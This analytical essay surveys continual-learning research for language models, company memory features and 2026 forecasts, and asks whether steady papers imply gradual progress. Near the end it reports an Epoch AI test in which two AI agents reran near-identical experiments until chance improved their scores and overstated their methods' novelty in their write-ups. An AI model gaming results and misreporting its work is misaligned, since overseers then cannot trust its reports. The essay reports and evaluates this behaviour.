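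The main benefit is that processing long texts takes less computation. Z.ai says in its documentation, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, that the model's mix of layers cuts computation, and Raschka sees most of the changes in K3 as efficiency measures.

All four companies also keep some form of attention in about a quarter of the layers. Experiments by Tandon and colleagues suggest why. Their model built from Gated DeltaNet layers and sliding-window attention found a planted pass key in only 7% of 128,000-token texts, compared with 99% for full attention. In K3.1 Pro, the 24 attention layers select at most 2,048 earlier positions for each query, which saves computation while leaving every earlier token available for selection.

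### Separate lines of work and how far researchers have tested them

Lookup tables, continual fine-tuning and memory outside the weights mostly grew out of separate earlier work. The tables go back to the product keys of 2019, while the fine-tuning methods draw on reinforcement learning and distillation. Only a few methods combine these lines of work. Sparse memory fine-tuning applies a fine-tuning method to a lookup table, and the Sleep framework uses Hope's memory levels together with distillation and SEAL's self-written training material.

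Sleep was also a response to particular weaknesses in Hope. Behrouz and colleagues argue that a model that consolidates only while reading mainly strengthens the memories it repeatedly recalls, and that it does not learn how new knowledge relates to its existing knowledge because it learns only from the current context. *VisionHOPE* (2026) applies Hope's self-modifying module to image models and limits the size of its updates to keep them stable.

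Even surveys of the field define its scope differently. Hou and colleagues include everything from weight updates to saved notes, whereas Huang and colleagues exclude full fine-tuning because it produces no separate memory that a system can attach to the model.

The next table compares the main methods that store what a model learns as numbers. Sizes are in weights.

| Method | Year | Largest model | Training data | Do updates outlast the session? | Have outsiders reproduced it? |
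|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet and KDA | 2024, 2025 | 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 15 trillion tokens (Qwen3-Next) | No | Yes, several companies use them |
| Key-value-binding layer | 2024 | 3 billion | 164 billion tokens | No | Yes, Tandon and colleagues ran a later version at this size |
| Titans | 2025 | 1.3 billion | 100 billion tokens | Only if the system saves the memory | Partly, in a small rebuild with mixed results |
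| SEAL | 2025 | 7 billion | 100 passages | Yes | Probably, since the Sleep paper reports very similar scores for it |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 2025 | 1.3 billion | 1,824 passages | Yes | A later version for already trained models also forgot little |
| TTT-E2E | 2025 | 3 billion | 164 billion tokens | No | None known, though the code is public |
| Hope | 2025 | 8 billion | 15 billion extra tokens | In some versions | Partly, in a tiny rebuild without a continual-learning test |
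| In-Place TTT | 2026 | 14 billion | About 35 billion extra tokens (4-billion-weight model) | No | An altered version with less training lowered scores |
| SDFT | 2026 | 14 billion | Small sets of example answers | Yes | Altered versions had mixed results |
| Sleep | 2026 | 8 billion | Mathematics problems and short texts | Yes | None known |
| Cortex | 2026 | 20 billion | Short texts, including 50 facts in sequence | Yes | None known |

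The designs used in the largest models discard what they learn. The methods in the table that keep what they learn have been used only in models with up to 20 billion weights, about 1/140 the size of K3, and they learn from small amounts of material. It is therefore still unknown whether thousands of lasting updates would work in the largest models.

In November 2026, Fan and colleagues described a 27-billion-weight model that can adjust its own weights. The education technologist Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, thinks people may one day cite their paper as "a major turning point". The researchers tested the model by giving it a damaged version of itself to repair, and larger models did this better. Repairing a known fault is easier to check than learning a client's preferences, because the researchers know how the model performed before they damaged it.

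### What the published work leaves out

Seven of the eleven rows in the table come from three groups. Ali Behrouz's group at Google developed Titans, Hope and Sleep. Yu Sun, Xinhao Li and Karan Dalal worked on both the 2024 layer and TTT-E2E, and Agrawal worked on both SEAL and SDFT. Well-known groups attract more attention, so they are probably overrepresented in a table of prominent methods. But the overlap helps explain why the ideas build on one another so visibly, and it means fewer people are checking them independently than you would expect from the number of papers.

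Nobody knows how many attempts failed and went unpublished. Suppose 20 groups each test an idea that has no real effect, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. About three of them will see a gain of more than 1 point. If only those three publish, the published gains will average about 1.5 points. Many of the gains in this field are between 1 and 3 points, and researchers often train each version only once.

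Di Nepi and colleagues' rebuild of Titans is one of the few published checks with mixed results. In a forecasting test, their version of the memory had a squared error of 0.487, slightly better than the best established model's 0.493. But they couldn't match the accuracy in the original Titans paper, which they attribute to their simpler version and to how sensitive Titans is to its settings.

Differences in setup also make scores from separate papers hard to compare. The recurrent network Mamba 2 found 5.4% of pass keys in texts of 16,000 tokens in Behrouz and colleagues' tests. Tandon and colleagues reported 49% for Mamba 2 on the same task, because their version also had a sliding window that covered half the text. The key-value-binding layers scored 88.4% in the Titans paper but 43% in the later version that Tandon and colleagues ran. To make their comparison fairer, Tandon and colleagues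 used the official code for the rival recurrent designs and consulted the researchers who wrote it.

Whether code is public affects which claims get checked. Liu and colleagues studied LaCT and ViTTT partly because the code for both was public, and left Titans and Atlas, a related Google design, for later.

Much less is known about unpublished work at leading companies. Outsiders could trace KDA and Gated DeltaNet because the companies that used them published their models' weights, which reveal the layers inside. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose the designs of their best models in as much detail. Google has published papers on Titans, Hope and Sleep, but they don't show whether any version of Gemini uses these methods.

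Secrecy could bias the picture in either direction, because companies might keep successful methods private and would have little reason to announce failed ones. Publication also lags behind research. Sun and colleagues began work on TTT-E2E in October 2024, more than a year before the paper appeared.

### Measuring the size of each step

A count of papers gives a rediscovery the same weight as a large gain, and it includes refinements that turn out to be useless. The next table gives the full results of Liu and colleagues' simplification of the language version of LaCT. Each row keeps the removals from the rows above it.

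| Feature removed | Perplexity afterwards (lower is better) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.43 | |
| Updates to all but the last layer of the memory | 15.93 | −0.50 |
| Rescaling the weights after each update | 16.31 | +0.38 |
| Extra layers in the memory | 16.23 | −0.08 |
| A separate learning rate for each token | 16.12 | −0.11 |
| Momentum | 15.97 | −0.15 |
| Orthogonalization, which evens out each update across directions | 16.80 | +0.83 |

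Four of the six removals improved the model's predictions. A paper that added all six features at once could have reported a gain of 0.37 over linear attention, and readers could not have known that most of the features made the model worse.

The gains reported for large released models are also hard to attribute to any single change. Moonshot reports that K3 scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, but that figure also reflects a new way of connecting layers and a larger set of experts. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next beat its 397-billion-weight predecessor on eight of fourteen tests with about a ninth of the training computation. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* describes changes to the attention layers, the phrase tables and the optimiser, so we can't tell from this result how much Gated DeltaNet contributed.

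A fair comparison of methods would use a fixed test and equal computation. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) comes close for designs such as Gated DeltaNet and KDA. It sets a budget equal to the computation Gated DeltaNet needs for 100 billion tokens, and uses the same optimiser settings, batch size and order of training text for every model. Its larger models have about 1.3 billion weights. However, it lists only one random seed for training, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

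Small choices can distort a comparison. When Tandon and colleagues switched to a newer tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, TTT-E2E's advantage over full attention grew by about 0.01, nearly as much as the 0.013 their smaller models gained from replacing key-value binding with the next-token loss. They also trained their models on the same number of tokens, not for the same amount of time. With equal time on the same chips, full attention could have trained on about 3.4 times as much text at short lengths, and TTT-E2E's small advantage might have disappeared.

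Each method's share of the gain also depends on the order in which researchers add the methods. Suppose replay alone raises a score by 4 points, a lookup table alone raises it by 4, and the two together raise it by 5. Whichever method is added second seems to contribute only 1 point. Averaging over both orders credits each method with 2.5 points.

With shares measured this way, researchers could test whether progress is granular or lumpy. Suppose ten methods together raised an agent's normalized gain from 0.05 to 0.35. Progress would be granular if no method contributed more than 0.05 of that increase, and lumpy if one contributed 0.2. The July 2026 comparison of eight methods is the closest thing to such a test for continual learning, but it tested each method separately, so it could not show whether their gains add up.

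## What was predicted for 2026 and what companies released

Several people at leading AI companies have made public forecasts about continual learning. With 2026 almost over, some of them can now be checked against the products companies released.

### The forecasts

In an interview released on 30 July by the Big Technology Podcast (2025), the host, Alex Kantrowitz, read out Patel's complaint that a model never gets past the abilities it has on release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, first played the problem down, saying that ten million Nobel-level biologists who couldn't read a new textbook would still make many breakthroughs. He also saw no technical reason why a context window couldn't hold 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime.

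He then compared continual learning to reasoning, which had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier but turned out to need mainly reinforcement learning. He said there was "maybe some evidence" that continual learning was also "not as difficult as it seems" and would be solved by scale plus a slightly different way of thinking. Transformer later dated the remark to August and quoted it without the "maybe".

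In early 2026, Amodei told Patel there was "a good chance" of solving continual learning within a year or two. He thought models could get most of the way to transforming the economy without it. Patel also asked when he would have no preference between a human video editor and an AI after working with each for six months. Amodei guessed one to two years, or perhaps one to three. He called this a 50/50 hunch, but was at least 95% confident it would happen within ten years.

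Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, made a bolder prediction on No Priors' *The 2026 AI Forecast* (2025), a podcast episode released on 19 December. According to Transformer, he said that continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026 and that robotics would start working much faster than people expect. Adaline Labs' *The AI Research Landscape in 2026* quotes the continual learning prediction as "will be solved", which means the same thing.

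In his own forecast, published by the Dwarkesh Podcast on 2 December 2025, Patel said AI companies would probably release "something next year which they call continual learning", and that it would be real progress. He thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. Once one company had some initial success, he expected its rivals to soon copy and slightly improve on it. By 2030 he expected significant progress and AI revenues in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but not the automation of all knowledge work.

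People at Google were more cautious. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Kantrowitz in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy* that a technique for changing the model itself over time "has not been cracked yet". He thought general AI was five to ten years away and would probably need one or two more big breakthroughs, possibly including continual learning. He thought the best earlier work was on game-playing systems such as AlphaZero, but he did not know whether those methods would work in the messier real world. When an investor asked Ali Behrouz how far Nested Learning had brought the field, he replied that it might be enough, "but I doubt that".

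Other researchers were also divided. Stephanie Chan said in her keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) that widely deployed agents of this kind might arrive "soon". In December 2025, Sources collected views on the year ahead in *Google’s rise, RL mania, and a party boat*. Ronak Malde, a former DeepMind engineer, called continual learning the next frontier and said it would need new architectures, reward functions and data sources. Paige Bailey, a developer lead at Google DeepMind, expected people to be talking about robotics and about world models, which simulate how physical surroundings behave.

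### Memory features

Most of what the companies released stores information outside the model's weights.

| Feature | Date | Where it keeps what it learns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT saved memories | April 2024 | A list of notes about the user |
| ChatGPT dreaming, first version | April 2025 | A memory record built from past chats, used alongside the notes |
| Fine-tuning of Gemini by customers | Available by January 2026 | Small matrices added to fixed weights |
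| Gemini Personal Intelligence | January 2026 | The user's data, placed in the context window |
| ChatGPT Dreaming V3 | June 2026 | A memory record with a summary the user can edit |
| Claude dreaming | Described in November 2026 | The agent's memory |

The most detailed account of such a feature is OpenAI's *Dreaming*. ChatGPT's original saved memories depended on strong cues, such as a user asking it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. ChatGPT forgot anything it hadn't saved, and the saved memories went out of date. In 2025 OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which reads past chats and selects what to keep without a user's request. OpenAI says this made ChatGPT much better at personalising its answers, but it was not good enough to replace saved memories.

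Dreaming V3, the 2026 version, is meant to work as a complete memory system. It also updates memories as time passes, so "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. Without that update, a model might recommend a late-night restaurant in Singapore to someone who is back in California. OpenAI launched Dreaming V3 for paying users in the United States and planned to extend it to other countries and free users over the following weeks.

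OpenAI judges these systems by whether ChatGPT carries useful facts forward, follows preferences and stays up to date. In one example, a user asks what to buy to get automatic flash exposure in underwater photography. Without memory, the model gives a general shopping list, but with memory it names a part compatible with the user's camera, housing and flashes. This is useful, but the model has only recalled facts about the user and has not become better at advising photographers in general. The preference tests are similar. For example, a model that remembers a user is vegetarian should suggest vegetarian restaurants.

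Anthropic describes dreaming more ambitiously, as part of how Claude can "learn from experience". This requires deciding what is worth remembering before knowing the next task. Anthropic files the article under context engineering, the practice of choosing what goes into a model's context window, so the memories probably reach Claude as text.

Hassabis described Google's Personal Intelligence as "first baby steps" towards an assistant that learns about its user. He wanted the model itself to change over time, which he saw as deeper than having a person's data in the context window.

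### Customer-specific training and new model versions

Vertex AI, Google's platform for building commercial AI applications, lets customers fine-tune Gemini with LoRA. This makes a lasting change to how the model computes, but the customer has to set up the training run, and the model learns nothing more from its daily work until someone trains it again. Transformer reports that each set of LoRA matrices takes up about as much storage as a short phone video, and that the method suits small adjustments better than large new skills. It also said OpenAI and Anthropic were probably using similar tools to reduce their training costs.

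As with Titans and Cortex, separate weights for each user make it harder to process many requests together. In August 2026, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* estimated that a model like DeepSeek V3 should process more than 2,400 sequences at once. One person using a fully separate set of weights might get less than a hundredth of that efficiency. A large company whose employees and agents send thousands of requests at a time could avoid most of this loss, so lasting changes to a model's full weights may reach big organisations first.

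Companies can also put new knowledge into the weights by releasing new versions. Gemini 3 was current when Hassabis spoke in January, and by October the *Continual Learning Exam* had tested Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash. That is at least one new version about every three months. This pace is not obviously faster than before, since Amodei said in July 2025 that a better model arrived every few months.

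A commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay of December 2025 recalled that in *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario of AI development, companies solve continual learning gradually, first by updating their models every month or week and then, partway through 2027, with a more human-like method. The commenter expected the real process to take longer. Companies have not come close to releasing numbered versions weekly, though they could change a model without giving it a new number.

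New versions make models better for everyone, but the models don't learn from individual users. Patel had rated models five out of ten at jobs such as choosing clips. By early 2026 he had raised that to perhaps seven, but he still couldn't help a model improve the way he would help an employee.

### Systems whose weights change in use

The two prominent announcements of late 2026 about models that change their own weights described research. In October, Google Research introduced the Sleep framework, noting that deployed models "remain largely static" and have a fixed knowledge cutoff. Behrouz and Mirrokni, who wrote the announcement, had an incentive to call the problem unsolved because they were presenting a solution. But their description fits the memory products, and the *Continual Learning Exam* also tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Gemini Flash models with fixed weights that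 autumn.

A month later, Fan and colleagues introduced their self-repairing model. Downes quotes their view that the separation between training and use is a limit of today's tools, not a law of intelligence.

In August, Patel still regarded continual learning as something for the future. He wrote that models were "forced to just write Markdown files from session to session", meaning plain text notes. An unreleased system could be further ahead. Patel points out that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but did not release it to the public until June, so a method that a company developed in the autumn might not be public yet.

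### How quickly rivals matched one another

OpenAI introduced saved memories in April 2024. By January 2026, Claude could look up information from earlier chats in a separate database, and Gemini had Personal Intelligence, so OpenAI's rivals took at most 21 months to offer something comparable. Anthropic described its own version of dreaming 19 months after OpenAI's first version. Both figures are upper limits, since a feature may have been available before the document that mentions it. OpenAI's dreaming keeps track of a person's life and preferences, while Anthropic's is for agents.

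Published designs can spread without any guesswork, as Moonshot's KDA layers did within little more than a year.

These cases are consistent with Patel's forecast that rivals soon copy a successful feature. But "soon" is vague, and he was talking about a first real success at continual learning, which would be much harder to copy than memory stored as text.

In December Patel had expected no company to gain a runaway advantage, but by August he predicted that the benefits of being ahead would accelerate, because the company with the most users would have the most experience to learn from. A customer can now start a software project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Claude Code. If the model had spent months learning the customer's business, switching would be like replacing an experienced employee with a new one who needed training.

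The two forecasts are compatible if rivals can copy the method but not what a model has learned from experience. The memory features released so far only test whether rivals can copy the method. ChatGPT's summary is text that a user can read and paste into a rival's chatbot, but lessons spread across a model's weights would be hard to transfer that way.

### How the predictions have held up

| Forecast | Made | Deadline | Position on 5 December 2026 |
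|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: less difficult than it seems | July 2025 | None | Too loose to judge |
| Patel: companies release something they call continual learning | December 2025 | End of 2026 | Depends on what counts as a release |
| Patel: human level takes another 5 to 10 years | December 2025 | About 2031 to 2036 | Open |
| Douglas: solved in a satisfying way | December 2025 | End of 2026 | Probably wrong |
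| Amodei: a good chance of a solution | Early 2026 | Early 2028 | Open |
| Amodei: an AI video editor as good as a human one | Early 2026 | 2027 to 2029 | Open |

Douglas gave a clear deadline but did not define "satisfying". He must have meant more than memory across sessions, because ChatGPT already had that when he made the prediction.

Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that a system would have to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and learn the lessons without overwriting old ones. No released product is known to meet this strict standard. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert would accept much less. He expects further scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning, whatever the mechanism. Even by that standard, the evidence is against Douglas's prediction,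 since the best method on Continual Learning Bench achieved less than a third of the possible improvement.

Douglas's prediction could still prove correct if a company releases a much better system in the last weeks of December, or if one already has such a system in private, since he said "solved" and not "released". His claim about robotics is impossible to judge without knowing how fast people expected robots to improve.

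Whether Patel's prediction about 2026 came true depends on what counts as a "release" and what companies "call" it. The main products are not called continual learning. OpenAI sells memory, Google sells Personal Intelligence, and Anthropic writes about agent memory. Google did call the Sleep framework a method for continual learning, but published it as research. Patel was right if a published method counts as a release. The more natural reading is that he meant a feature customers can use, because he went on to say that people playing with it would reveal how it worked, and Sleep does not qualify as that. His claim that the release would be real progress is easier to defend under either reading. Dreaming V3 corrects outdated memories that earlier versions left unchanged, and Hope with sleep beat the original Hope at learning new categories.

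Amodei's July 2025 remark had no deadline, and it can't be shown wrong without specifying how hard the problem seems. His later forecasts have dates, but "a good chance" gives no specific probability, and a 50/50 hunch is compatible with either outcome. He was confident that an AI will match a human video editor within ten years, but that forecast cannot be proved false until 2036.

The editor forecast might also come true without continual learning in Patel's sense. Amodei imagined a system that reads the history of past edits, watches earlier interviews, checks viewers' reactions and asks Patel's staff questions, all within its context window. He pointed to coding agents, which read a company's code and rarely draw complaints about lacking a year's experience there. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code serves as a written memory, which few other jobs have. If a system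 with fixed weights and very good notes satisfied Patel as an editor, Amodei could say either that continual learning had been solved or that solving it had been unnecessary.

The remaining forecasts can't be judged right or wrong. Transformer's article contains no date by which Sutskever or Karpathy expected a solution, and researchers don't agree on which papers would count towards Karpathy's "three or four or five". For example, many greeted Nested Learning as a breakthrough, but Liu told Transformer that it probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less".

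## Does a steady stream of papers show that the missing ability is arriving gradually?

The steady run of small gains since 2024 invites the conclusion that continual learning is arriving bit by bit and doesn't depend on an insight that nobody has had yet. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. Continual learning is the main ability that AI still lacks.
2. The papers advance continual learning itself, and not merely the handling of long texts.
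3. Their advances are small and add up.
4. The rest of the way will resemble the way so far.

If the first premise is false, the papers may still show gradual progress, but towards an ability that matters less than people think. If any other premise is false, the papers are a poor guide to how the ability will arrive.

### What models can do without it

Models became far better at paid work in 2026 without any known ability to learn lasting lessons from it. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects in fields such as architecture, graphic design, video and data analysis, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best system scored 2.5% when the test appeared in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 16.1%, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Anthropic's November announcement, *Introducing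 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2, more than sixteen times the best score thirteen months earlier.

Mathematics advanced just as quickly. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

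These results rule out a strong form of the first premise, that AI must learn on the job before it can do valuable or original work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted by Transformer, had already rejected that form in January, saying that models stuck at their current level without continual learning would still have a "transformational impact".

But a freelance project comes with a brief and ends on delivery, and a mathematician can state a conjecture in full before work on it begins. Neither requires the kind of knowledge a video editor builds up about one client over six months. Models still do poorly on tests that require learning from experience. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced one such test in July, built around a complex board game, and concluded that AI struggles to improve at the game by playing it.

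Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, thinks models improve quickly despite learning little from experience mainly because companies have widened and improved their training data. He doubts that models now need much less data to become fluent in a subject. In his December 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described a supply chain of firms that build practice environments for skills such as using a web browser or a spreadsheet. A human-like learner would not need such preparation. He accepted that teaching common tools once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn them separately, but this does not cover the small tasks specific to one workplace, such as the biologist's slides in his example.

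However, preparation in advance has covered more work than he expected. In the same essay, he wrote that models were becoming more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted, which is hard to reconcile with the rise in the Remote Labor Index since then. He also doesn't treat continual learning as the last gap, since he expected AI to need "X, Y, and Z" even after great progress on it. This supports only a weaker form of the first premise, that continual learning is one important gap and matters most in jobs that last for months.

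### Longer context or lasting learning

Much of the research does not meet the second premise, because most systems that update weights while reading discard the updates when the text ends. Self-distillation, sparse memory fine-tuning, Sleep and Cortex produce lasting changes, but people still prepare the material the models learn from. Bing Liu made this complaint about the whole field to the publication Transformer. Lampinen argues in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that researchers had long concentrated on the wrong problems.

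A commenter on *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* thinks the main shortage is data. The commenter suggests that Titans might already be crudely capable of continual learning without anyone knowing. Developers train such models on books, PDFs and snippets joined end to end, and almost none of this text shows someone failing, receiving feedback and improving. Companies could collect records of people learning this way at great expense, use reinforcement learning on tasks that reward learning, or build the tendency to learn into the architecture, as TTT-E2E comes closest to doing. If the commenter is right, the missing ability would be expensive to produce but would need no new idea, and papers about architectures are a poor measure of how close it is.

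Better long-context models might also learn continually by reading and writing notes, without any change to their weights. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks this can't work for learning a new subject in depth. In the discussion under *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), he proposes training a model on data with every trace of linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books.

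His reason is that the concepts depend on one another. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrices. A Transformer uses a fixed number of layers to compute each token, and information can't flow from a later layer back to an earlier one during that computation, so a long enough chain of unfamiliar concepts would use up all the layers. A student takes weeks to read the same books, but her brain changes as she reads, so matrices are already familiar when she reaches eigenvectors.

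Another participant replied that a model can get around the limit by writing, because the text carries the later layers' results back to the first layer. Reinforcement learning, they suggested, could train the model to write explanations that its early layers can interpret quickly, and to try another explanation when one fails. Byrnes answered that such notes are just more textbook material, which the model must again understand from scratch for every token.

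Nobody has run the experiment. Byrnes's argument is most convincing for learning a whole new field and much less so for ordinary work, since a client's preferences seldom form a chain of ten concepts that each depend on the last. The other participant also doubts that automating AI research would require much of this deeper learning, because the field's basic concepts are already well developed. Progress on long context could therefore provide a good part of what an employee learns in a new job, even if Byrnes is right about linear algebra.

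### Whether small gains add up

The methods reuse one another's ideas, but researchers have rarely measured whether the gains accumulate, and groups that find no gain seldom publish. Research on ordinary training suggests that combined gains may be smaller than the separate gains imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much computation each of several well-known improvements saves in small language models. Multiplying the separate savings predicted that a model with all of the improvements would need 21.7 times less computation, but it actually needed 7.9 times less.

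Other gains mostly add up. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained seven generations of model design on seven generations of training text. Adding one effect for the design and one for the text explained 88% of the variation in test scores. Better text and better networks fix different weaknesses, while two changes to the same network often fix the same one. By analogy, a lookup table and self-distillation might add up well, and two rules for limiting forgetting might not. The third premise is well supported for ideas and for the efficiency gains that led from DeltaNet to Kimi K3, but not yet for lasting learning.

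### The papers that came before the Transformer

Even if the advances were adding up, a decisive insight could still be missing. Papers on attention also appeared steadily before the Transformer. In 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention to a recurrent translation network, which could then use individual words of the source sentence instead of relying on one fixed-size summary. Over the next two years, other researchers used attention to caption images, answer questions about texts and judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most kept the recurrent network and added attention to it. In June 2017, researchers at Google removed the recurrence and built the Transformer around attention.

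Someone who surveyed this work in early 2017 would have seen regular papers, modest gains and ideas that built on one another, much as in continual learning today. They would have seen no sign that the next step would be a much larger advance than the earlier ones.

Bayes' rule shows how little a stream of papers can settle. Suppose someone begins with even odds between two hypotheses: that continual learning is arriving gradually, and that it awaits one insight. A steady stream of papers is almost certain if progress is gradual, say 95% likely. It is also likely if an insight is missing, because a famous unsolved problem attracts researchers and money. Say 80%, to allow for the chance that people would have given up. The probability of gradual progress after seeing the stream is

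(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.54

The two likelihoods are only illustrative, but any two that are close together would have a similarly small effect. The papers also shouldn't be counted separately, because they all came from the same interest in the problem and so aren't independent. Treating twenty of them as independent evidence of this strength would wrongly raise the probability to 97%.

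A different kind of evidence could change the estimate much more. Suppose three successive generations of models each gained a little more than the last from several months of work in one job. If that result were 60% likely under gradual progress and 10% likely while an insight was still missing, it would raise the probability of gradual progress from 50% to 86%.

### How unevenly past gains were distributed

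Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much of the improvement in training efficiency from 2012 to 2023 came from each idea. They trained small Transformers and LSTMs, the recurrent networks that preceded Transformers, and extrapolated the results to 2023 computing budgets. Because efficiency gains multiply, they assigned credit in proportion to the logarithm of each gain, so two tenfold gains each get half the credit for a hundredfold gain.

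| Change | Less computation needed by | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to the Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Correcting the balance between model size and amount of training text (the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022) | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | About 3,360 times | 100% |

This is lumpy progress by the definition used for continual learning. An earlier estimate put the total gain at 22,000 times, which leaves a factor of about 6.5 unexplained. Even if many small improvements accounted for all of that factor, the Transformer's share would still be about 59%.

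The figure of 352 depends on extrapolating from models with at most 29 million weights to training runs many thousands of times larger. Better settings for the LSTMs might narrow the gap, though the two largest changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the key parameter by 25%. The study also covers only training efficiency up to 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models and most of the effect of better data.

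Others have divided the credit differently. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the Transformer was worth almost two years of ordinary progress, which would be less than a fifth of those eleven years. Sanderson and colleagues, in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), agree that the Transformer's benefit depends on scale but credit a large part of the overall gains to changes that help at any scale, such as better ways of encoding word positions. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds the evidence for scale-dependence good.

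The choice of starting year explains part of the disagreement, because a measurement that starts in 2019, after the Transformer was introduced, can't show how the Transformer arrived. Patel and Han compared model designs from 2019 to 2025, beginning with GPT-2, and found that changes to the model saved a factor of 3.7 and better training text saved a factor of 12. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, guesses that improvements to the core learning method since 2018 amount to less than a factor of ten. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up by Gundlach's group, estimates a gain of 1.6 times a year with data and model size held fixed, which would compound to 27 times in seven years. All of these figures are consistent with fairly smooth progress after the Transformer arrived.

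The history of training efficiency is only one case, and training efficiency is not the ability to learn on the job. But that history does weaken the presumption that the next advance in AI will come in many small steps because most advances do, a presumption Hanson's general account of innovation would support.

An idea that transforms large models can look like one more modest improvement in small ones. According to Forethought, the Transformer's advantage over an LSTM was only about sixfold in training runs of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, but 28-fold at 10¹⁷. Researchers have tried the methods for lasting learning only in fairly small models, so the decisive method might already be among them. An advantage can also shrink, as the benefit of memory layers did with more training.

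### Patel's analogy with in-context learning

Patel gives the best case for the fourth premise, which is about the future. In the December essay he compared continual learning with in-context learning. The GPT-3 paper named that ability in its title, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, but GPT-3 only partly achieved it. Models have since become much better at understanding what is in their context windows, and the windows have become far longer. Patel expects continual learning to begin with a similarly partial success and to improve for years afterwards.

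This is why he expected no company to gain a lasting lead. He thought only a complete solution that arrived suddenly would let one company's agents learn from every customer and stay ahead permanently. He also expected diminishing returns from experience. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal, the next thousand less, and the millionth would rarely see anything the others had missed. Earlier advantages that people expected to compound, such as data from chatbot users, had done little to reduce competition. By August 2026 he had changed his mind about competition, but that doesn't undermine the analogy.

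The analogy describes what happens after a first success. GPT-3 was a striking first success, and it came from making a Transformer much larger, not from a series of papers about in-context learning. If today's methods are at the stage of GPT-3, progress may well be steady from here, but the analogy doesn't yet apply if they are at the stage of attention in 2016. The comparison with 2016 is at least as plausible, because no released system has shown lasting learning as convincingly as GPT-3 showed in-context learning.

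### Kokotajlo and automated research

*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, replied to Patel in the comments on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay. He still expected roughly what that scenario describes, in which small steps lead to a more human-like method, because AI would take over much of AI research. He argued that if continual learning is 10 to 20 years away at the current pace, then after a few years of normal progress, much faster research could complete the remaining 5 to 15 years of work in 1 to 3 years.

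Patel finds it very implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn will discover an algorithm that people have sought for most of a century. Kokotajlo replies that these systems only have to speed up the usual research process by writing code, running experiments and suggesting what to test next. He also thinks a company's AI agents could learn collectively even if each learns slowly. They could notice a skill they lack, build practice environments for it and train in them. The group might need a thousand times more data than a person, but tens of thousands of copies could collect it. He says this would fail for skills that offer few chances to practise, such as winning a war.

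*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which agents had to invent a training method as good as SDPO, the self-distillation method that learns from feedback, without having seen it. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 GPU hours and no internet access. Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both agents reran nearly identical experiments until they got a better score by chance, and both overstated how new and useful their methods were in their write-ups.

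Newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper still did not match its results, so both having an idea and carrying it out were difficult. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports a similar pattern from July. Agents given six days and the central questions of two unpublished papers completed all the engineering but made no substantial progress toward answering the questions.

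SDPO is one fairly small step in the stream of continual-learning papers. Agents that can't yet reproduce it are unlikely to be close to inventing a new principle. However, Epoch AI has tested only one invention so far, and Kokotajlo's claim concerns later systems. Owen and Bye call recent progress "exceptionally fast". The evaluation group METR reached a similar view in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and added that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

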